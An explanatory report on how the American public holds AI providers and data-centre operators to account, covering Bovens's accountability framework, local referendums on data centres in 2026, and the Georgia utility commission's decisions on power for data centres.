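# How the public can hold AI companies and the operators of large data centres to account

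## What it means to hold a compute operator or AI provider to account

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run in data centres, which are buildings full of servers with their own power equipment and cooling. Training an AI model, which means adjusting it on very large amounts of data until it performs well, takes thousands of specialised chips. Answering the requests of millions of users takes many more. The industry calls this processing capacity "compute". A few firms build the most capable current models, known as frontier models. Some of these firms also own and run data centres, as do other companies. Both model builders and data centre operators make decisions that affect people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Those people can respond through votes, regulators, courts, legislatures and assemblies of residents, though each of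 these can affect only some of what the firms do.

Engineers and regulators usually measure a data centre's size by its electrical demand in megawatts (MW). In *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government in New York, Scott (2026) puts a very large site at 100 MW, which is about as much electricity over a year as 81,000 American homes use. Industry estimates put more than 5,400 of the world's nearly 12,000 data centres in the United States. American data centres used about 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023, and forecasts for 2028 range from 6.7 to 12 per cent.

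*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on interviews with 2,140 American adults by the polling centre AP-NORC in late September 2026. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, while only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Eight in ten wanted the government to put a high priority on keeping AI under human control, but 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

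*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), attributes unease of this kind to two gaps in legitimacy. The first is procedural, because people who live near a planned data centre have little influence over it, even when the developer consults them. The second is structural, because a handful of companies, and a few people inside them, control frontier models under limited oversight. IHRB treats both as symptoms of a single failure of governance. They may well share a cause, but different public bodies would have to close them, and a remedy for one may not affect the other.

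### Bovens's definition

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. Bovens proposed this narrow meaning because, he complained, the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and people use it for almost anything they like in an institution.

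Under this definition, transparency, participation and control do not by themselves amount to accountability. A firm that publishes its water use is being transparent, but it has not accounted to anyone unless a specific forum examines the figures. When a firm consults residents before it picks a site, Bovens classes this as participation, because it feeds into a future decision and involves no judgement on conduct. Taxes, subsidies and direct orders can steer a firm without requiring it to explain itself, so they are forms of control but not of accountability.

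Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of a sanction, even if unused, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) reach the same view about AI laboratories in *Who Can Say No?*. They want a named person attached to every consequential decision, but concede that a record of names provides only answerability until it can lead to correction, repair or punishment.

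Pi, Lichner and colleagues' *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) applies Bovens's model to 43 disputes over AI and provides some evidence for this position. Two of the disputes involved well-documented harm and an active coalition of complainants, but had different outcomes. A copyright suit in the United States ended with the AI company Anthropic paying compensation and changing its practice on training data. Several European data protection authorities fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, but Clearview has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction. According to the paper, the outcomes differed because only the copyright complainants had a forum that could enforce its judgement. The 43 cases illustrate how this happens, but they can't show how often, because they are mostly disputes that drew press or legal attention.

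Bovens developed the definition for officials of the European Union, who hold power that voters have indirectly delegated to them. A private firm has no such power, so its duty to explain itself must come from a statute, a permit, a contract or its own promise. The definition still applies to firms, because many forums, such as courts, never delegated anything to the people they judge.

The definition's loose treatment of consequences causes more trouble. Bovens counts informal consequences, including bad publicity, and cases where the forum only makes recommendations and another body acts on them, as with an ombudsman. By that standard almost any large company is accountable for almost everything it does, since a newspaper can always embarrass it. So it matters which consequence follows and how badly it affects the firm.

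According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025), holding an actor to account requires a forum that can request information, discuss it with the actor and impose a sanction.

1. *What can the public find out?* Often very little. In Peculiar, Missouri, as Pi and colleagues recount, a developer's non-disclosure agreements prevented elected representatives from sharing details of a data-centre project with their own residents. Scott cites a count by the advocacy group Good Jobs First: 36 states subsidise data centres, and 11 of them disclose which companies get the money.
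2. *Who judges?* The judge may be a court, a commission, a council or the voters. It matters whether the judge can question the firm and whether it is independent of it.
3. *What happens to the firm?* Possible answers include a refused permit, a fine, a higher electricity price, a court order, a bad week in the press, and nothing. Bovens explicitly includes vetoes, so a forum that can block a firm's decision counts here even if it never punishes anyone.

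### Operators and AI providers

An operator develops, owns or runs data centres. An AI provider builds AI models and offers them to others. Google does both, but many providers rent much of their compute. In those cases, one firm is accountable for the data centre and another for the model.

The data centre site in Abilene, Texas, involves an unusually long chain of firms. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Stargate secures 11.6 billion dollars for mega data center* describes the plan at the financing stage, under which the developer Crusoe would run the site and help pay for it, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would supply further money, and the cloud company Oracle would lease the site for 15 years. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a directory entry by the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Epoch AI estimates that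 the computing equipment draws 824 MW and that the site cost $31.2 billion. It draws on satellite and drone images, company disclosures and regulatory filings, which suggests that the firms publish little of this information in one place.

At the Abilene data centre, Crusoe and Oracle are operators and OpenAI is the provider. A neighbour kept awake by the cooling fans has a complaint against an operator, while someone misled by a chatbot has a complaint against the provider, even if the provider has never owned any land there.

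Outsiders cannot easily tell who contributed what, and so whom to blame, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Firms can use this confusion to their advantage. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued in a discrimination suit that employment law did not apply to it because its customers made the hiring decisions. The court rejected the argument, Pi and colleagues note, but the plaintiffs first had to spend time and money defeating it.

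The value of a promise also depends on this distinction. In February 2026 Anthropic pledged to cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause. Critics whom Scott cites pointed out that the pledge excludes sites where Anthropic leases capacity and includes no method for calculating or enforcing the payments.

### Who holds which lever

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on where data centres may be built or how they must operate. Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* calls the result a patchwork, and finds that many jurisdictions moved from trying to attract data centres to restricting them in 2025 and 2026. The table lists the main powers over data centres and the bodies that hold them.

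| Lever | Who holds it | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Land use | City and county councils, planning commissions | Rezone land or refuse to; attach conditions to a permit |
| Electricity | State utility commissions for retail supply; the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for interstate transmission and wholesale power | Set the price and terms on which a site gets power |
| Water and air | State environmental agencies, partly under federal programmes | Limit water withdrawals, discharges and generator exhaust |
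| Tax breaks and bonds | State legislatures, local governments, development agencies | Grant, shorten or end public support |
| Company law | Courts and state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states | Investigate and sue the firm; enforce the duties in its charter |
| Model regulation | State legislatures, Congress and, for models on the European market, the European Commission | Demand information and tests; fine the provider; restrict a model |

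Land-use approval is the first lever, and the one residents meet most directly. A developer who wants to build on farmland typically needs the local authority to rezone it or issue a special-use permit. UC Davis researchers report that in Lyon County, Nevada, where no state or county rule fixed where data centres could go, the planning commission voted unanimously in summer 2025 to rezone more than 500 acres of farmland for a data-centre campus. Some residents worried about the water.

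A higher level of government can take away a lower level's power to regulate, which lawyers call preemption. West Virginia, for example, forbids its counties and municipalities to limit the creation of data centres "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026). States can also restrict data centres themselves, as New York did in 2026, when its governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an executive order that imposed a moratorium, a temporary legal halt, on new data centres across the state.

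The division of state and federal authority over electricity is just as unsettled. According to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*, FERC had never asserted jurisdiction over connecting retail customers to the grid, because the states had always regulated it. In June 2026 it nonetheless ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for very large customers. In October it rejected most of a plan that would have let one of them, PJM, cut power to large customers who had not brought matching new generation. FERC objected partly because the plan intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

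The federal government has also treated land and models as separate matters. The Trump administration wants a federal law that would override state AI laws, but its executive order of December 2025 exempted state data-centre laws from that plan. The Regulatory Review cites a warning from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, that states with "onerous" AI laws could lose federal money under the same order, with no exemption for data-centre laws.

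An operator answers to several bodies at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. It answers to the council for noise, the utility commission for costs and the environmental agency for exhaust. Each applies its own standard, so satisfying one does not satisfy the others.

### One data centre, two kinds of authority

Imagine that an operator builds a 500 MW data centre on farmland outside a small town and rents all of it to an AI provider, which uses it to train a frontier model. The size is realistic, since Mississippi has granted tax exemptions to a $10 billion, 500 MW campus in Meridian. At full load, a site of this size would use as much electricity as about 405,000 homes, by Scott's conversion rate.

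The operator first asks the town council to rezone the land. The council can hold hearings, ask for noise and traffic studies, attach conditions or refuse. The state utility commission sets the terms of electricity supply, perhaps through a large-load tariff, which has special terms for very large customers and aims to prevent other customers from paying their costs. The state environmental agency decides on the diesel generators and water use. Several public bodies have examined the building closely by the time the first training run starts, but none has had any reason to ask what the model will be able to do.

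Now suppose the provider's tests show that the finished model can help an amateur break into computer networks. The council's power is over land use, so it cannot demand the test results or delay the model's release. Closing the building would not help much by then either, because a trained model is a set of files that the provider can copy to another data centre with suitable chips.

A model regulator, by contrast, can demand those test results, fine the provider or keep the model off the market, depending on its statute. But it has no say over the farmland, the river or household electricity bills. If it blocked the model, the operator could rent the same chips to another customer, and the noise from the data centre's fans would continue.

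Towns collectively have some power over AI models, because every frontier model depends on compute. The Regulatory Review cites an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of data-centre development in 2025, and delay on that scale could make compute scarcer for everyone. But no town can choose which models it slows, and a provider that loses one site can look for another. Only a national legislature could make data-centre construction across the country conditional on AI regulation. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 would do this by halting construction nationwide until legislation is in place to protect the public from the dangers of AI.

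### Votes and assemblies

The public can act on these bodies, or sometimes in their place, through a few standard procedures.

- An **initiative** is a measure that citizens themselves put on the ballot by collecting signatures on a petition.
- A **referendum** is a public vote on a decision that a governing body has made or proposes to make, such as a council's rezoning of a site.
- An **advisory vote** asks voters for their opinion and leaves the decision with officials, who may disregard the result.
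- A **citizens' assembly** is a body of residents, chosen by lottery so that the group mirrors the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The lottery is called sortition.
- A **stakeholder assembly** is a meeting of invited or self-selected people and organisations. It can bring in those with most at stake, but it cannot claim to mirror the population.

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, wants assemblies to look for common ground that a large majority of members can accept. It cites an OECD count of almost 600 assemblies around the world by November 2021. A Harvard Law Review chapter, *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, classes assemblies as "co-governance", in which lay citizens receive part of the power to decide, and contrasts this with one-off input such as an election. That label overstates the power of many assemblies,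 because members who get a serious hearing still have no share of the decision if the government may shelve their recommendations.

A binding result takes legal effect whether or not officials agree with it, while an advisory result takes effect only if someone else chooses to act on it. In Bovens's terms, a binding vote on a data centre is strong on consequences and weak on questioning, because voters can stop a project but cannot question the developer through their vote. A citizens' assembly tends to be the reverse, because its members can question witnesses for days but cannot make a firm do anything. An assembly becomes part of holding a firm to account only when the firm, or a government with power over it, has to answer the assembly.

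Even a binding vote can decide only what the government that holds it has the power to decide. If townspeople vote down a rezoning, their council must comply, but a state legislature can still override both the voters and the council.

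## Local votes on data centres in the United States

Port Washington, a small city near Milwaukee, Wisconsin, held the first American referendum on data centres on 7 April 2026. Vantage Data Centers was developing a $15 billion campus there with OpenAI and Oracle, and residents who opposed it put a measure on the ballot requiring the city to get voters' approval before granting a developer tax incentives of $10 million or more. About 66 per cent voted for it (Washington Examiner, *Wisconsin town becomes first to restrict data centers as pushback grows nationwide*, 2026). The measure covers only future deals, so it does not affect Vantage's campus, but its backers hoped that opponents elsewhere would copy it (Katzenberger, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, 2026).

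In *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, a count for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, McCauley (2026) lists 47 votes up to 13 November and classes 46 of the results as limiting data centres. Forty-one of the votes took place in ten states on 3 November, the day of the midterm elections. Ohio held 21 of these and Illinois seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

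Those 46 results differ a good deal in legal force. Of the measures put to voters on 3 November, *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 27 against data centres that passed and 13 in favour of them that failed. Nine of these 40 were non-binding advisory questions. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) therefore overstates the results in claiming that voters in every contest but one either banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

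American opinion is also less one-sided than the near-unanimity suggests. Most of the measures reached the ballot because opponents of a project collected signatures, so towns content with their data centre rarely appear in the count. Still, Trapnell cites a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

### How a measure reaches the ballot and what it can do

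In September, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) listed 38 local ballot measures on data centres for the year. Petitions had put 31 on the ballot, and local governing bodies had referred the other seven. Nine were advisory, while the other 29 would change a law or charter, or settle a zoning decision or development agreement.

State law determines whether residents may petition and how many signatures they need. In Arkansas, all 576 counties and municipalities have an initiative and referendum process, according to Ballotpedia's *Laws governing local ballot measures in Arkansas*.

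Wilmington, Ohio, held a fairly typical referendum. The city had rezoned four parcels of residential land for industry to make room for a $6 billion data centre. In March, a group called Wilmington Residents for Responsible Development filed 1,529 signatures to challenge the decision. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, it needed 1,122 valid signatures, 35 per cent of the number of people who had voted in the last election for governor. On 3 November, voters rejected all four rezonings.

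The measures of that day took several forms:

| Kind of measure | Example from 3 November 2026 | Effect if the restrictive side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Five places in California, Florida and Ohio | No new data centres |
| Size cap | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury in Ohio, at 25 MW | Only smaller data centres may go ahead |
| Moratorium | Three measures in Maine, for six months each | New projects wait |
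| Rezoning referendum | Wilmington, Ohio | The land keeps its old zoning |
| Voter-approval rule | Grove City, Ohio, for projects above 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day | Each large project needs its own vote |
| Condition on public money | Perry, Ohio | Large developers that want certain tax incentives must give the community a financial guarantee |
| Advisory question | Nine questions, seven of them in Illinois | Officials learn what voters think |

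The line between a full and a partial ban is unclear. Trapnell lists five Ohio towns that approved outright bans and Bonatesta only three, probably because Ballotpedia counts a ban with narrow exceptions as partial. The difference matters little for AI, because a 25 MW cap excludes any site like the one in Abilene, which runs at hundreds of megawatts, while allowing a hospital's or bank's server hall.

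A developer could avoid a cap on each building's power demand by splitting one campus into several smaller buildings. Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on 15 December on a measure that would prevent this by applying its 25 MW limit to the combined demand of multiple data centres.

An advisory vote does not legally bind officials, but they may still have reason to heed it. In Wrightstown, Wisconsin, a large majority voted against data centres in an advisory vote. One voter told NBC 26 that if the village board ignored the result, voters would have to replace the board (*Village of Wrightstown voters say no to data center development*). Voters in Festus, Missouri, had already removed all four council members standing for re-election in April, after the council approved a $6 billion data centre, according to E&E News' *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal*. In Bovens's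 terms, the Festus council was the actor and the voters were the forum. The developer lost some allies, but the election did not itself revoke the data centre's approval.

### Why Harwood voted the other way

The exception on 3 November was Harwood, a town of fewer than a thousand people near Fargo, North Dakota, where voters rejected an amendment to the city's charter by 325 to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The amendment, proposed by residents, would have set a procedure for approving any large industrial project, requiring an independent review of the technical information, at least one public hearing, fuller disclosure to the public, and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence. Several headlines described Harwood as the town that voted in favour of data centres, but the ballot did not ask voters whether they supported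 them.

The amendment would not have affected the project that prompted it. Applied Digital, a Texas developer, was already building Polaris Forge 2, a 280 MW data centre for Oracle to use, on land that the council had rezoned in September 2025. Harwood's voters were therefore deciding on rules for later projects, and nobody had yet proposed one.

Mayor Blake Hankey argued that the rules would also apply to other businesses and would be too expensive for a city of Harwood's size to administer. The regional chamber of commerce and a group of residents paid for mailers against the amendment. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for it, also blames the ballot summary, which he says someone rewrote to make the proposal sound more burdensome. If he had read only that summary, he told the Minot Daily News, "I probably would have never voted 'yes' myself" (*Residents challenge narrative behind data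 center vote*, 2026).

The vote totals don't show which of these explanations is right, but voters could have disliked this rule for any of these reasons without wanting another data centre. Elsewhere, voters could stop something at no obvious cost to their town, whereas in Harwood they had to weigh a new expense for their city government against a future risk.

### Clarksville's vote on bonds

On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, a town of just under 10,000 people, voted more clearly in favour of data centres. They approved financing for a $6.6 billion data centre that the Californian company Serverfarm is building next to the local hospital (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The town voted on two measures, which brings the year's count to 46 results against data centres and three in favour.

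Groundwork for the $6.6 billion data centre began quietly in 2022, and the project then received zoning and council approvals with little controversy (Platt, 2026, *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center*). One resident, Karen Fawley, had heard about it from a friend, but learned that construction had begun when she looked out of her mother's hospital window in January 2026 and saw machines clearing the hillside.

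The money came before the city council in July. At a meeting in the middle of the month the council postponed a decision on up to $55 billion in industrial development bonds. A "community benefits package" that members had been due to discuss dropped off the agenda. About a hundred people then went to a town hall that residents had organised, having sent in more than 80 questions. Two of the six council members came and could not answer many of them, while the mayor held a separate meeting at the same hour. Later in July the council passed two ordinances:

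- One allowed up to $50 billion in bonds for equipment and improvements, and a lease of that property to a company called Hatchbo LLC.
- The other allowed up to $5 billion in bonds for land, and a lease to SF ARK1, LLC.

Both also authorised an agreement for "payment in lieu of taxes". In a typical deal of this kind, the city issues the bonds, buys the property with the proceeds and leases it to the company, whose rent repays the bondholders. Because the city is the legal owner, the company owes no ordinary property tax and makes a negotiated payment instead. The bonds are normally a debt of the project rather than of local taxpayers, but the public gives up part of the tax. The $55 billion is a ceiling of more than eight times the project's announced cost, which leaves room for a great deal of equipment.

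Opponents collected 425 signatures against each ordinance, enough to force a referendum on both. A no vote would have cancelled the ordinances, along with the leases and the tax arrangement, but it would not have withdrawn permission for the data centre, because land use is a separate decision. A City of Clarksville ordinance adds data centres to the uses allowed in the city's industrial districts, and the council can make such a change by majority vote. After a no vote, Serverfarm could have kept building with private money and paid ordinary property tax, or asked the council for a new deal.

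That may help explain the result. Someone who disliked the building could still vote for the bonds because the crane was already up. The town also had reasons to want the money. Two manufacturers had closed plants in the area, and Eddie King, a council member at the town hall, said young people were leaving for lack of good jobs. His colleague Christel Thompson had visited a data centre in Oklahoma whose taxes helped build a science and technology centre for students.

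Voters in Stillwater, another Oklahoma town, had already approved a deal that let the utility OG&E sell power to a planned campus. In return, the city would get a fee of about $2.25 million a year for each data centre, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Stillwater residents vote in favor of power agreement*. Two towns are limited evidence, but the results suggest that voters respond to the terms on offer as well as to data centres themselves.

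### What happens before the vote

A referendum can only challenge a decision that officials have already made. Residents then need time to read the decision, organise and collect signatures, while a developer that has kept its plans private has already had much longer to prepare.

Non-disclosure agreements lengthen that head start. Developers ask officials to sign them while they are still negotiating for land and power, when publicity could raise prices or alert competitors. *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the mayors of Harwood and Fargo both signed agreements with Applied Digital in July 2025. The project became public in August, and the Harwood council approved it in September. Swartz says residents had about three weeks between hearing of the project and the start of construction.

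Applied Digital denies that it left people out. Its vice president Nick Phillips told Rogelberg that the company holds town halls, public forums and one-to-one meetings well beyond what the law requires. Both accounts could be accurate, because residents can attend many meetings in a few weeks and still have no chance to affect a decision that their mayor has been discussing in confidence since the month before.

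In April 2026, the board of the economic development corporation of Clark County, Arkansas, voted unanimously to sell a 991-acre site for about $11.4 million to an entity called DC Devco LLC. The company that would use the land was still secret and was to identify itself only before the sale closed, according to Phelps (2026), in *Data center eyes Clark County, set to buy mega site*. The corporation later terminated the agreement.

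Some cities agree to a project before they have any rules for it. According to a draft ordinance, the City of Little Rock authorised a memorandum of understanding for a 300,000-foot structure and other buildings in April 2025, but adopted standards for data centres only in June 2026. Another of the city's drafts, *An Ordinance to Establish a Temporary Eighteen-(18) Month Moratorium*, would halt approvals of very large data centres and require studies and public disclosures on water, noise and emergency services, which residents would have wanted before the city agreed to the project.

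Opponents in Clarksville had the same complaint. Their online petition, *Stop the Mega Data Center in Clarksville, Arkansas*, states that the planning commission approved the first phase without a public hearing on energy, water, noise or the environment, and that the company had not named its end customer. Aaron Pilkington, the local state representative and a supporter of the project, denied that officials had kept people uninformed, and asked whether critics expected television advertisements. Fawley thought the city and the company could have done more to inform people, and that residents could have paid more attention to their local government.

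### What a "no" achieves

Wilmington's referendum is about as strong as a local vote can be, because nobody can lawfully build a data centre on land zoned for homes. The developer can still apply for another rezoning or look for another site. Most of the other restrictions are weaker against projects that already exist.

Under the legal doctrine of vested rights, a new local ban on data centres may not apply to projects already under way. In most American states, a developer that has a valid permit and has spent substantial sums in reliance on it may finish under the rules that applied when it started. Some states protect the developer as soon as it files a complete application. Developers therefore have a legal reason to move quickly, and the weeks saved by a non-disclosure agreement can help them secure these rights before a ban passes.

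A refusal may also lead to a lawsuit. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, declined to rezone farmland for a data-centre campus. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks, and the project went ahead with some conditions and payments to the community. Although the board made this decision rather than the voters, a developer can challenge a ballot measure on similar grounds, and a rural township seldom has the budget for a long case against a developer that large.

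State governments can overrule a local vote, as West Virginia has done in advance, and Congress could do the same. A town's own council may also change a measure, so Swartz's group chose a charter amendment, which it saw as harder to change than an ordinance.

Some developers change a project after a refusal instead of dropping it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a data centre called Project Blue, which would have given it access to city water. The developer kept the same site, outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. This partly satisfied residents who worried about the desert's water supply, but not those who wanted no data centre.

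Other projects are cancelled or moved elsewhere. Microsoft withdrew a plan for Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the region. This was a complete victory for Caledonia, but it did not necessarily change the total amount of compute Microsoft intended to build. The estimate of $156 billion in blocked or delayed projects in 2025 does not show how common each outcome is, because it combines delayed projects with blocked ones.

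A moratorium has the more modest aim of pausing development while a government writes its rules. Hollis, Maine, votes on 8 December on a 180-day pause. In November, its select board extended the proposal to smaller data centres by lowering the threshold from 25,000 square feet to 2,500. Developers can return as soon as a pause ends, so whether a town gains anything depends on what it does during the pause.

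Elected bodies can also impose a pause without a ballot, though not always easily. In May, the governing body of Pulaski County, the most populous in Arkansas, appeared to have passed a year-long moratorium after the clerk recorded ten votes in favour. A review then found that only eight of the 15 members had voted for it, short of the two thirds needed for an emergency ordinance, so the moratorium failed (Vrbin, 2026, *Data center moratorium in Arkansas' most populous county didn't pass, review finds*). At the same meeting, a vice president of the electricity company Entergy Arkansas had given a presentation in favour of data centres.

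A statewide pause would stop developers from avoiding one town's ban by moving a project to the next town. Legislators in Georgia, Maryland, Oklahoma, Vermont and Virginia introduced bills for such a pause in early 2026, and New York now has one. A bill in Maine did not become law, and the state instead has an advisory council on data centres, which is due to report in January 2027, after several Maine towns have voted.

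### The case against deciding by vote

Critics can object that a ballot offers only yes or no, so a resident who would accept a data centre that was quieter, paid full property tax and stood farther from the school cannot vote for one. The measures in Grove City and Perry partly answer this objection because they set conditions rather than prohibitions. Port Washington's rule may work in a similar way, since a developer whose tax incentives must survive a public vote has a reason to offer better terms at the start. In most towns, however, a small group of campaigners or the council drafts the conditions. A deliberation among residents, with time to question the company, would suit that task better than a campaign.

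Lack of information is a more serious difficulty. Few voters can judge a cooling design or a bond lease, and Harwood's experience suggests that a vote may depend heavily on a ballot summary that most people read once. But much of this ignorance comes from the firms and officials who control the facts. Clarksville's residents sent in more than 80 questions before their referendum and got few answers at the town hall. That seems a poor reason to leave the decision to the people who did not answer them. The prospect of a decision can also make people pay attention. Fawley said after the town hall that she needed to know more, and she and her husband began to take part in local affairs.

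The strongest objection to local votes is that a town can veto a data centre whose benefits go largely to outsiders. Millions of people use AI systems, and a state may gain tax revenue and construction jobs from a site that one small town refuses. If every town refuses, nobody gets the data centre, including people who would have welcomed its effects. Supporters usually reply that the burdens are just as uneven, since noise, generator exhaust and the loss of farmland fall on neighbours who had no vote on the decision to build more AI. Higher electricity bills, however, can spread across a utility's whole territory, and no town vote can control them. Mahoney connects the ballot measures to Black environmental organisers' long-standing demand for a meaningful say in whether polluting facilities come to their communities at all. He writes that data centres are more likely to be in communities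 of colour, and cites the campaign against the facility run by Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee.

That argument supports giving every community a say, but the votes of 2026 gave one only to places where state law allows petitions and someone had the time to organise one. If a project rejected in such a town moves to a poorer one without a petition process, or to a state that forbids local limits, the vote has protected one community by shifting the burden to another.

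## Elected and appointed electricity regulators in Georgia and Ohio

Residents of a town that turns down a data centre may still help pay for one through their electricity bills. If the developer builds elsewhere in the same utility's territory, the utility may need new power plants, lines and substations, and it recovers their cost from its customers. A state utility commission decides how much of that cost households pay. Voters elect the commissioners in Georgia, while the governor appoints them in Ohio.

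### How a commission sets prices

An electricity utility is usually the only company whose wires reach a given house. States permit this monopoly because a second set of wires would be wasteful, and in return a commission controls the price. In a rate case, the commission decides how much the utility may collect from customers each year, normally with a formula like this one:

allowed revenue = operating costs + taxes + depreciation + (rate of return × value of the utility's equipment)

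The commission then divides that sum among households, businesses and large industrial customers. The last term in the formula is the return to the utility's investors and lenders, so a utility that builds more can earn more. Someone outside the company therefore has to judge whether it needs a new plant or line.

Georgia's commission certifies new power plants in advance. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC, 2026), this is a step towards letting the utility charge customers for them later. Ohio has separated electricity generation from delivery. AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, mainly runs the wires, so the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) has more say over lines and terms of service than over power plants.

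A commission regulates the utility, not the data centre. The Georgia Public Service Commission (2025) states that it does not approve the construction, location or operation of data centres. Even so, a commission gives the public a kind of influence over data centres that land-use law does not. A council normally decides once, about one piece of land, before construction starts, whereas a commission's decisions cover the utility's whole territory and are revisited every few years. Those later decisions still affect the operator, because it needs electricity for as long as the servers run. Utility managers must also give sworn evidence and answer cross-examination, which is much closer to Bovens's idea of a forum than a ballot is. However, the utility answers the questions, and the operator's own conduct comes up only where it affects the cost of supply. An operator that generates all its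 own power off the grid can avoid most of this scrutiny.

### The Georgia elections

On 4 November 2025, two Democrats unseated two Republicans on Georgia's five-member commission. Peter Hubbard beat Fitz Johnson, and Alicia Johnson beat Tim Echols. Both winners took nearly 63 per cent of the vote, according to the broadcaster GPB (2025), and were the first Democrats to win a statewide election to a state-level office since 2006.

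Electricity bills were the main issue. Kristi Swartz's *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (2026) reports that the commission, then entirely Republican, had approved six rate increases in three years, adding a total of $43 a month to the average household's bill. PowerLines' *Georgia Elects Two New Public Service Commissioners* puts the rise at 33 per cent. The news service Capitol Beat reports that the winners also campaigned on data centres' demand for electricity. Many voters blamed the data centres for their bills, so the results can't show how much each issue contributed. These were also the only statewide contests that day, and a mayoral race in heavily Democratic Atlanta may have lifted the winners' margins.

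The new members were to take office on 1 January 2026. Before then, the old commission had to decide on the largest expansion in the history of Georgia Power, the state's main utility. The company wanted 9,885 MW of new capacity, mostly gas plants and batteries, on top of the roughly 22,000 MW it already had. It expected 80 per cent of the new power to go to data centres, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025).

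Two environmental groups asked the commission to postpone the vote until 20 January. The AJC (2025) reports that the chairman, Jason Shaw, refused because the commission had set the schedule months earlier and had already heard much of the testimony. His argument was reasonable, since people who judge a case should have heard the evidence, but his refusal also allowed two commissioners whom voters had just removed by a wide margin to take part in the decision. On 19 December, the commission approved the whole expansion 5–0. Julie Jabaley, whom officials had escorted out of an earlier hearing, told the commissioners that a yes vote would show disrespect for thousands of petitioners, according to GPB (2025).

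The commission's staff had first recommended approving only about 3,000 MW, with more to follow once data centres made firm commitments, according to NRDC's *Georgia Commission OKs Largest-Ever Energy Request Dominated by Speculated Data Centers*. The staff worried that customers would have to pay for plants nobody needed (stranded assets). They then reached a settlement that gave Georgia Power all 9,885 MW. In exchange, the company promised to cover the cost itself from 2029 to 2031 if the expected customers failed to appear.

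Once in office, Hubbard and Johnson voted to reopen the decision, but the three remaining Republicans outvoted them in February 2026 (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Georgia PSC declines to rethink Georgia Power expansion for data centers*).

### What the elections changed

The 2025 election therefore changed neither the December decision nor the February one. Its effect on a later case is harder to judge. OpenAI plans a $20 billion campus in Effingham County, near Savannah, that would use up to 3,200 MW, more than any other customer in the state. Under rules that the all-Republican commission adopted in 2025, its staff review Georgia Power's contracts with customers of 100 MW or more and can object if the terms do not protect other customers from the cost. The staff had never objected before, but Tom Bond, the commission's director of utilities, told commissioners that they would this time unless the company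 agreed to changes (Kann 2026, *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center*). Alicia Johnson argued that such a large customer should expect a matching amount of scrutiny.

Georgia Power extended the deadline and negotiated. Kann and Swartz (2026) report in *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* that the company promised not to make other customers cover lost revenue if OpenAI or another data centre ends its contract early. It also promised $15 a month of "downward pressure" on an average household's bill from 2029 to 2031, up from the $8.50 it had offered in December. The staff then approved the contract.

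The new commissioners may deserve some credit for these terms, but they were a minority, and the staff already had the power to object before the election. A 3,200 MW contract might have alarmed the staff under any commission.

The prospect of an election may have influenced rates more than its result did. In July 2025, four months before the vote, the commission and Georgia Power agreed to freeze base rates until the end of 2028. In May 2026, with two more seats on the ballot that autumn, the commission approved a separate reduction of about $4 a month. The timing suggests electoral pressure, though both sides may have had other reasons.

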